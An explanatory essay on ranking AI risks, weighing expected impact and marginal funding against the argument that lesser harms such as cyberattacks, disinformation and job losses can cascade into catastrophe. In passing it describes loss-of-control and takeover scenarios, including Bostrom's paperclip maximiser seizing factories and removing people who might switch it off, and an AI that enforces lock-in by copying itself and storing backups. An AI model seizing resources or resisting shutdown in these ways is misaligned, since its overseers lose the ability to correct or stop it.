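# Ranking AI risks: expected impact and the lesser risks that can cascade into catastrophe

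## What it means to rank AI risks, and where the disagreement lies

Ranking AI risks means deciding which possible harms from artificial intelligence should get money, researchers and political attention first. They range from existing problems, such as fraud and biased hiring software, to human extinction. One camp ranks the worst outcomes highest and concentrates on them. Another holds that lesser harms deserve attention in their own right, because they can interact, weaken institutions and set off a catastrophe.

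Suppose a funder has two proposals but can give only one grant. One team wants to study how to prevent loss of control, in which advanced AI systems act against people's intentions and people can no longer stop or correct them. The other wants to protect power grids from cyberattacks that AI makes easier.

Real funders pay for both kinds of work, but a funder with only one grant has to choose between them. *The Alignment Project* of the UK AI Security Institute, a fund with government, company and charity backers, awarded over £27 million in its first round to more than 60 projects on keeping AI systems reliable and under human control. The same institute, in *Strengthening AI resilience*, announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each (£4 million at most) for protecting infrastructure and social systems, though none is specifically about power grids. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the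 age of AI* lists the security of critical systems and human control of AI models among its four areas of work.

The grid threat is already partly here. In August 2026 US agencies warned of "an active threat" from AI-generated malware aimed at the small industrial computers that run pumps and other equipment in the energy, water and farming industries, as TechRadar reported in *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*. But as of March 2026 hackers had not managed a large-scale breach of the US grid, according to McDonnell (2026) in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*. The research organisation GovAI estimates in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* that causing $100 billion of damage would require a blackout that hits around 100 million people for roughly a week, about ten thousand times more disruption than any grid cyberattack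 on record. Attacks that do $10 billion of damage look much easier. Loss of control over advanced AI has no comparable record of past disasters to scale up from, so estimates of its probability rely on argument and expert judgement.

### The terms

The word "risk" has several meanings, and a list that mixes them can be hard to rank. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates four: an unwanted event that may happen, a cause of such an event, the event's probability, and the probability multiplied by the consequence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, mixes the first two. It has an entry for harm to people who act on false beliefs, which is an unwanted event. It also has an entry for competition between AI developers, which is a cause, because developers in a race are more likely to release unsafe systems.

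It is safer to use "risk" for a possible source of harm and separate words for the quantities. Severity is how bad an outcome would be if it happened. Expected impact is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over all the outcomes a risk could lead to. In Kasirzadeh's single-outcome example, a chatbot has a 1% chance of giving wrong medical advice and the average liability claim is $500,000, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation.

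Researchers try to put such figures on AI harms. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, a study of malicious programs that spread by themselves, reports a 2025 pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters. In a scenario where AI let many moderately skilled attackers build elite hacking tools, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total expected damage that year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Both questions were necessary because the probability of one very damaging worm doesn't determine the expected damage from all worms.

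The two most severe categories of harm are catastrophic and existential. Catastrophic harm is very large, but recovery is possible. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, set the threshold at roughly a tenth of the world's population affected, and give the Black Death and the 1918 influenza as historical examples. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would qualify even if everyone survived. Philosophers still disagree about the exact definition. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value, a choice that affects borderline cases. On an expected-value definition, a war that left humanity alive but very likely to die out might already count.

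A cascade is a process in which one failure causes others, which cause more. When one power station fails, the stations that take over its load can overload and fail too. A risk factor is a condition that raises the probability of a catastrophe without being one itself. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a 2020 interview, the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote a book on existential risk, measured a risk factor by how much lower the total risk over the next century would be without it. His example was war between great powers. He put the total existential risk over the century at one in six and guessed that removing the threat of such a war would cut it by about a tenth, a reduction of one in 60. By that estimate, war contributes far more to the total than asteroids do, even though an asteroid could wipe out humanity directly and Ord does not count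 war among the direct threats.

### Three questions that run together

"Which risk should come first?" can mean at least three things: which risk is largest, which one shrinks most for a given amount of effort, and which set of efforts does the most good together. An example with invented numbers shows how much the answers can differ.

Suppose that over the next decade loss of control has a 1% chance of killing everyone, about 8 billion people. Its expected impact is 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million deaths. Suppose also that AI-enabled attacks have a 20% chance of causing outages that kill 1,000 people and a 1% chance of causing a blackout that kills 100,000. Their expected impact is (0.2 × 1,000) + (0.01 × 100,000), or 1,200 deaths. The expected impact of loss of control is more than 60,000 times larger, and it would still be larger if the probability of loss of control were one in a million.

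The funder can't eliminate either risk, though. The grant's value depends on the marginal reduction, meaning how much total risk falls when a little more effort goes to one problem. Suppose the control grant removes a millionth of its risk and the grid grant removes 1% of its own. The control grant then averts 80 expected deaths and the grid grant 12, a ratio of less than seven to one, compared with 60,000 to one for the total risks.

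An event can also have a knock-on effect, which is the change it makes to the probability or severity of other events. If the huge blackout would cause enough disorder to raise the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, that adds another 0.01 × 0.001 × 8 billion, or 80,000, expected deaths to the grid's total.

| | Loss of control | Grid attacks, direct deaths only | Grid attacks, with the knock-on effect |
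|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 80,000,000 | 1,200 | 81,200 |
| Share of the risk the grant removes | one millionth | 1% | 1% |
| Expected deaths averted | 80 | 12 | 812 |

The grid grant now comes out ahead by ten to one, although loss of control remains by far the larger risk. This result is fragile, because the two grants would be almost level, at 800 and 812, if the control grant were ten times as effective as assumed. Nobody has measured these shares, and they affect the answer as much as the size of the risks does.

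In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord's method was to multiply a problem's importance, tractability (how easy it is to make progress on) and neglectedness (how little effort it already gets). He then adjusted for the particular opportunity, since some can be a hundred times better than others. Importance roughly measures the size of the problem, while the other factors concern what a grant can change.

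It is not obvious whether a funder should consider AI safety or grid security more neglected, because even a crowded field can have gaps that are cheap to fill. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that this philanthropic funder alone committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The US Department of Energy runs Project Armor, a five-year programme to harden energy sites, according to MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid*. Yet an energy official told McDonnell that some small rural utilities that supply military bases have only one person working on IT.

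The question about sets of efforts arises only when there is more than one grant, which is always the case for the world as a whole. Ord advised asking what marginal change one would like to see in the world's whole portfolio of attention. A portfolio is a set of efforts chosen together, taking into account how their results overlap or depend on one another. Working down a ranked list ignores those connections. For example, a second control project might mostly repeat the findings of the first, while a working power grid would help people respond to any AI emergency. In *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, the UK AI Security Institute describes its own programmes as complementary, with tests of AI models showing how much a model can help an attacker and research on infrastructure showing how much damage the attacker could then do.

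Expected deaths also can't simply be added up when risks overlap. If the extinction that follows the blackout in the table would happen through loss of control, its 80,000 expected deaths are already counted in the 80 million. Ord made the same point about risk factors in general, noting that their contributions need not add up to the total because removing one can remove part of another.

### The two positions

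The case for concentrating on the worst outcomes starts with their severity and the lack of a second chance. People can learn from a blackout, a fraud wave or even a pandemic and do better next time, but no one would be left to learn from extinction. Grey and Segerie note that this irreversibility leads some researchers to prioritize preventing unlikely but extreme scenarios, alongside work on present harms. People who hold this view can accept that lesser harms have knock-on effects, and many would count those effects to see whether they amount to much. They also worry about losing focus. Ord thought the idea of a risk factor useful but called it "a dangerous observation", because almost anything worthwhile, including education, lowers existential risk a little. People who adopt the idea may drift into general good works that already have plenty of support and leave specific, neglected dangers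 unaddressed.

The case for giving lesser harms their own weight is that they can combine into catastrophe. Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive pathway to existential catastrophe, through one abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative pathway, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes irreversible collapse. On this view, a society that has lost trusted information, stable jobs and secure infrastructure can no longer withstand a shock it would once have survived. If "social" and "existential" risks are listed separately, no one tracks how they combine. Kasirzadeh asks for "equal attention" to how social risks compound, but does not ask anyone to stop studying superintelligence. The shock in Kasirzadeh's main scenario, set in 2040, is an AI-driven attack on power grids across three continents, so the funder's grid proposal seems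 less narrow on this view.

### Facts, method and values

Part of this dispute is the factual question of whether lesser harms really cascade into something unrecoverable, and how often. Ord was doubtful about "double catastrophes" because two independent events that each have a one-in-100 chance coincide only once in 10,000. Kasirzadeh could reply that the harms are not independent, because disinformation, job losses and cyberattacks would share a cause and wear down the same institutions. Ord accepted that this kind of correlation would change the odds, and he said that few people had tried to work them out. Kasirzadeh doesn't work them out either, but offers a thought experiment and leaves simulation and measurement to later work. GovAI's analysis gives reason to doubt one part of that scenario. It finds that the hard part of a $100 billion attack on the US grid alone would be coordinating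 strikes on dozens to hundreds of targets. The scenario's attack on three continents at once would be harder still. A badly weakened society might fall to a much smaller shock, but how weak it would have to be is an open factual question.

People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about method. The two grid columns in the table describe the same world, but one counts only the people an outage kills directly, while the other adds the later catastrophe that the outage makes more likely. An assessor who uses the narrow count will find that lesser harms hardly matter, partly because that method leaves out their later effects. The wide count can overstate those effects, because an analyst can attribute part of some later disaster to almost any harm, and a generous one can assign shares that add up to more than the total risk.

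People also rank risks differently because their values differ. Suppose a disaster kills a tenth of humanity and the survivors recover fully. Extinction would be ten times worse to someone who counts only people alive today, but about 10,000 times worse to someone who also counts a thousand future lives for each present one, because extinction removes those future lives and the disaster does not. The first person would therefore consider a one-in-100 chance of the disaster as bad as a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction, while the second would consider it only as bad as a one-in-a-million chance.

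## The case for concentrating on the worst outcomes

The simplest form of the case counts only people alive today. If AI has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion of them, the expected impact is 8 million deaths. A lesser harm with a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people has an expected impact of 5,000 deaths. The first figure is 1,600 times the second, even though the lesser harm is 500 times as likely. The chance of extinction would have to fall to about one in 1.6 million for the two expected impacts to be equal.

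The 0.1% is only an assumption. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if the leading arguments for existential risk from AI are weak, present harms from AI and problems such as poverty and climate change become relatively more attractive to work on. But the estimate would have to be far too high to reverse the comparison. Even if 0.1% is a hundred times too high, the expected deaths are still 80,000, sixteen times the figure for the lesser harm.

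### A lower bar for bigger disasters

Price (2023) uses the title *Big Bang, Low Bar* as a slogan for a rule of risk management: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Suppose a planner thinks a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths, or 100 expected deaths, is just worth acting on. The same planner should then act on a chance of human extinction as low as one in 80 million.

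Price, a philosopher, was answering a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and deal with present risks. He objected that the editors treated a false alarm and a missed danger as equally bad. An emergency room, by contrast, accepts many false alarms so that it rarely misses a heart attack, and Price thinks people who want to set existential risk aside should likewise carry the heavier burden of proof.

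He also suggests using commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, about one per 10 million flights, as a crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could end the species. A 0.1% risk is 10,000 times higher. Official estimates may not be much help in checking whether a technology meets such a standard. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about one in 100.

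The rule gives only limited support to concentration, because it covers when a planner should take a risk seriously but not how much of the budget that risk should get. Price wants people to work on short-term and long-term AI risks together, partly because the same regulators will have to handle both. The rule also needs some limit, or anyone could demand attention by describing a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny, so the puzzle of very small probabilities and vast stakes does not arise yet.

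### Adding future generations

Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that extinction is worse than its death toll alone suggests, because it also prevents every later life. His thought experiment, which Thorstad recounts in *High risk, low reward*, compares a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. The second war kills about 1% more people, but Parfit thought it was many times worse.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom built a rule for setting priorities on this idea. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) traces the rule to a 2003 paper in which Bostrom argued that utilitarians who add up everyone's wellbeing should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He later proposed maxipok, a rule of thumb that anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential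 catastrophe.

The argument for maxipok assumes that future people matter as much as present ones. There could be far more of them, so most of what is at stake lies in the future. An existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all of that future, while other disasters leave survivors who can rebuild. If this is right, even a small change in the probability of existential catastrophe outweighs almost anything else a person could do. With a thousand future lives for each present one, a 0.1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of about 8 billion lives, compared with 8 million if we count only people alive today.

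*Total existential risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that Toby Ord treats existential catastrophes as differing only in probability. This assumption makes ranking much easier, because each risk needs only one number. Permanent collapse might be somewhat better or worse than extinction, but that difference is tiny compared with the gap between either one and a future in which humanity flourishes. Ord's figures for the next century are one in ten for unaligned AI (roughly, AI whose goals conflict with people's), one in 1,000 for climate change and one in 10,000 for all natural disasters together. On that scale, AI is a hundred times as important as climate change.

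The entry gives two exceptions. First, a future full of extreme suffering would be much worse than an empty one, so it should not count the same as extinction. Second, some technologies, most obviously AI, raise both the value of the future and the risk of losing it, so a scale that records only their contribution to catastrophe leaves out their benefits. A cyberattack that humanity will certainly recover from scores zero on this scale, unless the assessor counts how much it raises the chance of something worse.

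### What an extra dollar changes

People who favour concentration usually get from the size of a problem to the value of a grant with the three factors that Ord multiplied: importance, tractability and neglectedness. The version that 80,000 Hours uses defines them so that their units cancel:

- Importance is the good done for each percent of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percent of the problem solved for each percent increase in resources.
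- Neglectedness is the percent increase in resources that an extra dollar represents.

Multiplying these factors gives the good done per extra dollar, measured here as the reduction in risk. The 0.1% extinction risk carries 8 million expected deaths, so solving 1% of the problem would avert 80,000. Suppose the field already spends $100 million, and a 1% increase in spending would solve 0.01% of the problem. A $1 million grant is a 1% increase, so it would avert 800 expected deaths. If the field already spent $1 billion, the same grant would be a 0.1% increase and would avert only 80.

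These figures are invented, but they show why size still matters so much. No grant can avert more deaths than the problem causes. The lesser harm has 5,000 expected deaths, so a grant for it would have to remove 16% of the harm to match the 800. Some grants might do that, but none could avert 8,000 deaths, however cheap the solution, while a better idea for reducing the extinction risk could. For the largest risks, however, tractability is usually the least certain of the three factors. If nobody knows how to reduce a risk, its size doesn't justify funding another attempt that won't work.

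### Why a small donor should pick one cause

Landsburg (1997), in the Slate article *Giving your all*, argued that a small donor shouldn't split money between two good causes. If the aid charity CARE is the best place for someone's first $100, it is almost certainly the best place for the next $100, because the first gift has barely changed the problem. Investing is different because buying Microsoft shares makes "a serious dent" in the problem of adding technology stocks to a portfolio, so the investor can move on to another goal (quoted in *Charitable Diversity*, 2007).

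*The one charity theorem* proves the point in a few lines. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the extra money each charity gets, and let u be the total good done. For small sums, u is approximately

u(0) + g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + …

where g₁ is the good that the next dollar does at the first charity, g₂ the good it does at the second, and so on. The total is largest when all the money goes to the charity with the highest g. Interactions between the donor's own gifts drop out, because they depend on products such as x₁x₂, and the product of two small quantities is much smaller still. Uncertainty about which charity is best doesn't change the result for a donor who wants to do the most expected good, since that donor still has a best guess.

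The proof depends on the sums being small. According to Econlib (2008), donors would have to be both extremely wealthy and extremely generous to turn the most important cause into the second most important. Coefficient Giving and national governments may well spend enough to do this in fields as small as AI safety, so they can't simply follow the rule.

*On giving to charity* raises another objection, that the total amount people give isn't fixed. Someone who hears a second appeal may give more overall rather than just move money from the first cause. That seems right as psychology, but it doesn't help a donor who has already settled on a budget.

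Landsburg's argument also doesn't show which cause is best. In the invented figures for the two grants, the grid grant averted ten times as many expected deaths as the control grant once we included the knock-on effect. A small donor who believed those figures should give everything to the grid grant. So the argument supports concentrating on the best marginal opportunity, which is work on the worst outcome only if the earlier steps hold.

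### If the danger never passes

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts expected value and the importance of future people, but thinks the argument from future generations is flawed. He argues that preventing extinction this century secures a long future only if humanity also survives the centuries after it.

His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives each century a value v and the same probability r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At 20% risk per century, that is only four centuries' worth of value, and at 0.1% it is 999. If some effort cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risk unchanged, the chance of extinction this century falls by fr. Surviving the century is worth v/r, the value of this century plus everything expected after it. The effort is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv, which does not depend on r.

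So in this model, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk was 20% or 0.1%. Removing all of it is worth only one century. When the risk is higher, a 10% cut lowers the chance of catastrophe by more, but the future that the cut helps save is also shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly.

Thorstad then makes the assumptions more generous. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half of the present century's value when the risk is 20% per century, and 50 times its value when the risk is 0.2%. If the value grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5 and 49,950 times the present century's value, respectively. In the constant-value model at 20% risk, cutting the risk in every future century by 10% is worth only about 0.56 centuries. The value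 of a cut becomes very large if a short dangerous period is followed by lasting safety. Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls this period the time of perils. The table shows the value, in centuries, of a 10% cut in this century's risk if the risk stays at 20% per century during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
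|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a drop. Space settlement would protect people against asteroids, but by Ord's figures natural disasters are a very small part of the total risk. In a model by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, and this eventually pushes the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the main worries, AI and engineered pandemics, come from technology. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally, which they may not.

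He sets aside, in a footnote, the argument that AI itself might end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks. This is a big omission for anyone ranking AI risks, because many people who work on AI safety expect the transition to advanced AI to be a danger humanity faces once, and hope that well-designed systems would afterwards help guard against other dangers.

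A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier forum version of Thorstad's argument, makes this reply in detail, arguing that cheap detection could stop biological threats, aligned AI could block misaligned AI, and AI systems could enforce treaties indefinitely. The commenter thinks civilisation is more than 50% likely to reach some such robust state if it survives, and notes that Thorstad's conclusion needs near-certainty that it won't. The table supports the point about near-certainty, because someone who gives a one-in-ten chance to the 160-century case and otherwise expects 0.1 centuries still gets an average of about 16 centuries.

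Another reply in the same discussion, which seems just as strong at first, is that survival is evidence of safety, because worlds that survive for many centuries are mostly worlds where the risk was low all along. Suppose the risk per century is constant and equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%. The average risk is about 10% now, but only about 2% for a civilisation that has survived ten centuries.

This doesn't rescue the argument by itself, as someone else in the thread explains. The large risk reduction comes from the dangerous worlds and the long future from the safe ones, and it is easy to combine the two by mistake. In the example, a 10% cut in risk is worth a tenth of a century in each kind of world, and therefore overall, but multiplying the average cut in risk by the average length of the future makes it look worth about five centuries. The large values come only from worlds that are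 dangerous now and become safe later.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* grants that Thorstad's considerations might make reducing existential risk a hundred times less valuable. But if there is a 0.01% chance that Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² future people is right, the expected number is still 10⁴⁸, and dividing that by a hundred hardly matters. This reply works only for someone willing to base the decision on very unlikely but enormous futures.

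The number of future people is also in dispute. *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers, 2025) summarises Thorstad's objection that many estimates assume the population will grow to whatever available resources can support, although fertility has fallen below replacement as countries have become richer. Ryan Greenblatt replies in the same thread that low fertility is unlikely to last indefinitely, and that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds. Trammell defends the long-term view with the example of asteroid monitoring, where the benefits are small but relatively easy to estimate. Karthik Tadepalli objects that this example does little to support AI risk reduction, which is what most people who hold the view fund. Trammell agrees that he isn't defending that work.

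Thorstad's objection weakens the claim of astronomical value more than it weakens the ranking, because one century of human existence is still worth a great deal. If that century amounts to roughly 8 billion century-long lives, then cutting this century's risk by a millionth is worth about 8,000 of them, even in the simplest model. In Thorstad's example of a grant that might do less good than fighting poverty, the grant cuts the risk by only one trillionth.

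### Futures between catastrophe and success

Maxipok also assumes that futures are either catastrophes worth almost nothing or successes of roughly equal value. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and think it is probably false. In their example, terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control would permanently make the future 5% less valuable.

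If a future without that government is worth 100, refusing the government gives a 99% chance of 100, for an expected value of 99. Accepting it gives a certain 95. Maxipok favours accepting, the worse option, because the rule depends only on the probability of catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi separate the two effects. Accepting the government gains 1 by avoiding catastrophe and loses 5 by making the surviving future worse, for a net loss of 4.

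Bostrom anticipated part of this. He wrote that the concept of existential risk would be less useful if plausible futures varied continuously in value, but he suspected that many sufficiently good civilisations would move towards the best possible path over time. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this, since an immortal dictator might learn what is morally right and not care, or might avoid learning it. They also reject the idea that value has a ceiling which most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. Even if goodness had a ceiling, badness might not, and the worst futures could then differ enormously in value.

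I think their best argument is simpler. Different groups could end up controlling different parts of space, some using their share well and others badly. The value of the whole could then be almost any fraction of the maximum, and a small shift in who controls what would change that value without causing or preventing an existential catastrophe.

MacAskill and Assadi argue that lock-in, in which civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely to leave, is at least as likely this century as extinction. This is their reply to the objection that only extinction has lasting effects, and that dictatorships and bad laws eventually pass. An advanced AI system could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it can copy itself, store backups and check that its goals haven't changed.

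Defenders of maxipok can still keep much of the rule. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the forum version of the argument, suggests that most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been. Those lock-ins would count as existential catastrophes, so maxipok would already cover preventing them. The commenter accepts some exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a good civilisation and a bad one. The case for maxipok as a rule of thumb depends on how many exceptions there are, which nobody knows.

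Not every lesser harm is a priority. MacAskill and Assadi would replace the focus on existential risk alone with a list of "grand challenges", meaning events where the decisions surrounding them change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Ordinary fraud wouldn't qualify, but the survival of democracy in the most powerful countries might, because a dictator who held power for only a few decades could use advanced AI to keep it permanently. A harm that weakens democratic institutions could therefore be very important even if it doesn't make extinction more likely.

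### If only people alive today counted

If we leave out future generations, the opening arithmetic doesn't change, because it never included them. Price's rule also holds, since 8 billion deaths are enough to set a very low bar. The three factors and Landsburg's argument work for any measure of good. Thorstad's objection mostly no longer applies, because it concerns the value of later centuries, and he allows that some efforts may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today.

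Suppose a $1 billion programme would remove one percent of a 0.1% extinction risk. It would avert 80,000 expected deaths at $12,500 each, which a funder could compare with the cost of saving lives in other ways. This estimate counts only people alive today, so it would exclude a catastrophe in 2200.

If only present lives counted, maxipok and Ord's common scale would no longer be justified. A permanent dictatorship that killed nobody would not be nearly as bad as extinction, while a war that killed 99% of people would be almost as bad as extinction. There would still be good reason to concentrate on the disasters that could kill the most people. But if preventing extinction saved the same number of people as preventing a disaster from which humanity would recover, there would be no reason to prefer preventing extinction.

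## The argument that lesser AI harms can build into a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh argues that comparing AI harms one at a time leaves out how they combine. A cyberattack or a wave of unemployment ranks far below extinction if humanity can recover from it. But a society that could survive each of several harms alone might not recover if they arrive together.

Kasirzadeh's 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies* turns the decisive pathway (one abrupt event) and the accumulative pathway (many smaller harms) into two hypotheses. The usual example of the decisive pathway is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It seizes factories and energy to make them, and removes people because they might switch it off. Kasirzadeh finds the same picture in Toby Ord, who treats a catastrophe as a single event, not a combination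 of events that is bad in sum. Ord wrote that a true existential catastrophe "must by its very nature be the decisive moment of human ...".

Kasirzadeh thinks this leaves out catastrophes with many smaller causes. On her accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms wear down society's resilience, its ability to absorb a shock and recover, until a trigger causes society to collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to serious harm.

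The two hypotheses are closer than they sound, because Kasirzadeh's pathway also ends in an event. Ord could call that event the decisive moment, since his definition doesn't limit how long the causes take to build up. The difference matters for where to intervene. Preventing the trigger makes sense if it does most of the damage. But if years of weakening do most of it, many different triggers could cause the catastrophe, and blocking one would only delay it until another occurred.

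### Four stages

Kasirzadeh takes her method from systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another. She describes four stages: an initial disturbance, its spread through a network, compounding effects that amplify it, and a sudden change once the system passes a threshold.

The food crisis of 2022, described that year in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Systemic Cascading Risks*, is a real example of such a cascade, though AI played no part in it. Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted the grain supply because the two countries supplied almost a third of the world's wheat and barley exports. The disruption spread through trade to Egypt, which got about 85% of its imported wheat from them and where wheat prices rose by 44%. Governments then made the shortage worse by protecting their own supplies. Indonesia temporarily banned palm oil exports, and India banned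 wheat exports after a heatwave damaged its crop. Sri Lanka, which had been under pressure since the start of the pandemic, ran out of foreign currency and defaulted on its debt, and protests drove its president from office.

In Kasirzadeh's AI examples, a bug in one model causes failures in the systems that depend on it, or one system's mistakes grow as others build on them. Disturbances can also feed back on themselves, as when a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.

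The decisive pathway can go through the same stages. Its disturbance is a single superintelligent system that can reach almost every part of society, and each gain in computing power makes the next gain easier. On the accumulative pathway, many ordinary AI systems each damage a few parts of society, and the damage compounds where those parts interact. Kasirzadeh's diagram includes partial recoveries, but the overall trend is towards greater fragility. Her account includes no mathematical model, although researchers have such models for some kinds of cascade.

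The food crisis supports the early stages of the argument better than the last stage. Shocks clearly spread and compound, and they can bring down a government, but the food crisis did not cause civilisation to collapse.

### The "perfect storm" scenario

Kasirzadeh's main illustration is a thought experiment she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, AI runs much of daily life by 2040, and all five problems have been getting worse for years.

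Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and each successful manipulation leaves people more open to the next. Hackers break into household devices and combine them into botnets that can attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Constant surveillance erodes privacy and leads people to censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into rival American and Chinese blocs.

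Surveillance is probably the best documented part of this background. Kasirzadeh cites a phone-hacking campaign against opposition politicians in Greece and spyware that Poland used against civil society groups. Her evidence on self-censorship is thinner. She cites a 2024 study as showing that it rises with AI surveillance across multiple societies, but that study was qualitative research in Uganda and Zimbabwe.

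On weapons, she cites an experiment in which researchers repurposed a drug-discovery system to design toxic molecules. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) reports that the system generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents within six hours. The experiment involved designing chemicals, whereas small laboratories in the scenario produce pathogens.

There is some evidence of job losses too. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) cites research on online labour markets which found that writing and coding job posts fell by 21% after ChatGPT appeared, and that image-creation posts fell by 17% after image generators did. These are large drops in exposed kinds of work, but far below 40% of all jobs. Kasirzadeh stipulates the 40% and 70% figures.

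The catastrophe begins when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The table follows it from there.

| Step in the scenario | Evidence for something similar | What Kasirzadeh stipulates |
|---|---|---|
| The attack blacks out three continents | Failures spread across grids in North America and Europe in 2003 | An attack far larger than any on record |
| Financial markets collapse | A small trading error can set off a chain of automated responses | A worldwide crash in markets that AI has already destabilised |
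| Economic collapse leads to riots | Protests followed the economic shocks of the pandemic and the food crisis | Unrest in many countries at once |
| Distrust blocks efforts to restore order | Misinformation spread widely during the COVID-19 pandemic | Distrust deep enough to stop recovery |
| AI failures spread to healthcare and communications | None cited at this step | The whole step |
| Regional conflicts grow into larger wars | None cited at this step | The whole step |
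| Civilisation cannot recover | None | The whole step |

The evidence doesn't cover the step in the scenario where the catastrophe becomes existential. Kasirzadeh also doesn't discuss that long blackouts across three continents would shut down many of the data centres that run the propaganda, surveillance and automated trading. The blackouts, which are the scenario's trigger, would therefore weaken some of the harms that are meant to make them fatal.

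### Lesser harms as risk factors

A less ambitious claim is that lesser harms make some familiar existential threat more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues divide catastrophic AI risks into malicious use, competitive races, accidents within organisations, and rogue AIs that people can't control. In one example of how these connect, a race leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its AI systems leaks, and somebody with harmful intentions gets hold of it. They conclude that people should not focus only on targeting existential risks directly, partly because these are tied to lesser risks and partly because society was becoming more willing to tackle a range of AI risks.

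They wrote this in 2023 about a field that they believed had historically concentrated on targeted work, such as technical research on controlling AI. The example is convincing because it is short and each step has an obvious cause. It makes a good case for funding information security or trying to slow the race, but not for work on biased hiring software, which isn't part of the chain. Whether a lesser harm deserves extra weight depends on whether somebody can describe a chain like this for it.

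In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) tried to map such chains for AI that existed or was clearly on the way. They also count as a risk factor anything that makes people less able to respond to a catastrophe. Misinformation is an example, because a government fighting a pandemic needs people to trust it enough to accept quarantines and vaccines.

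Their map connects AI's effects on states, companies, citizens and the flow of information to six sources of existential risk. Tension between states affects five of the six, for example by making nuclear war more likely or by encouraging developers to cut corners on safety in an arms race. AI surveillance affects only one, the risk of a permanent repressive regime. Cybersecurity contributes only indirectly, through its effect on relations between states, whereas in Kasirzadeh's scenario a cyberattack triggers the collapse directly.

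Some arrows on a map like this matter far more than others, so counting them is a poor way to rank harms. By Ord's figures, raising the risk from unaligned AI from 10% to 10.1% would add as much to the total as doubling the risk from climate change. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give no numbers and call any such comparison speculative at best. They also mostly leave out the ways AI could reduce existential risk, so the map can't show whether AI's net effect through any of these routes is good or bad.

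*Systemic Cascading Risks* describes a longer chain of events leading to AI risk, in which shortages and economic shocks bring extreme governments to power, distrust grows between countries such as the United States and China, and agreement on how to govern advanced AI becomes harder. It recommends securing supplies of food, water and energy because the same measures help against wars, pandemics and climate shocks.

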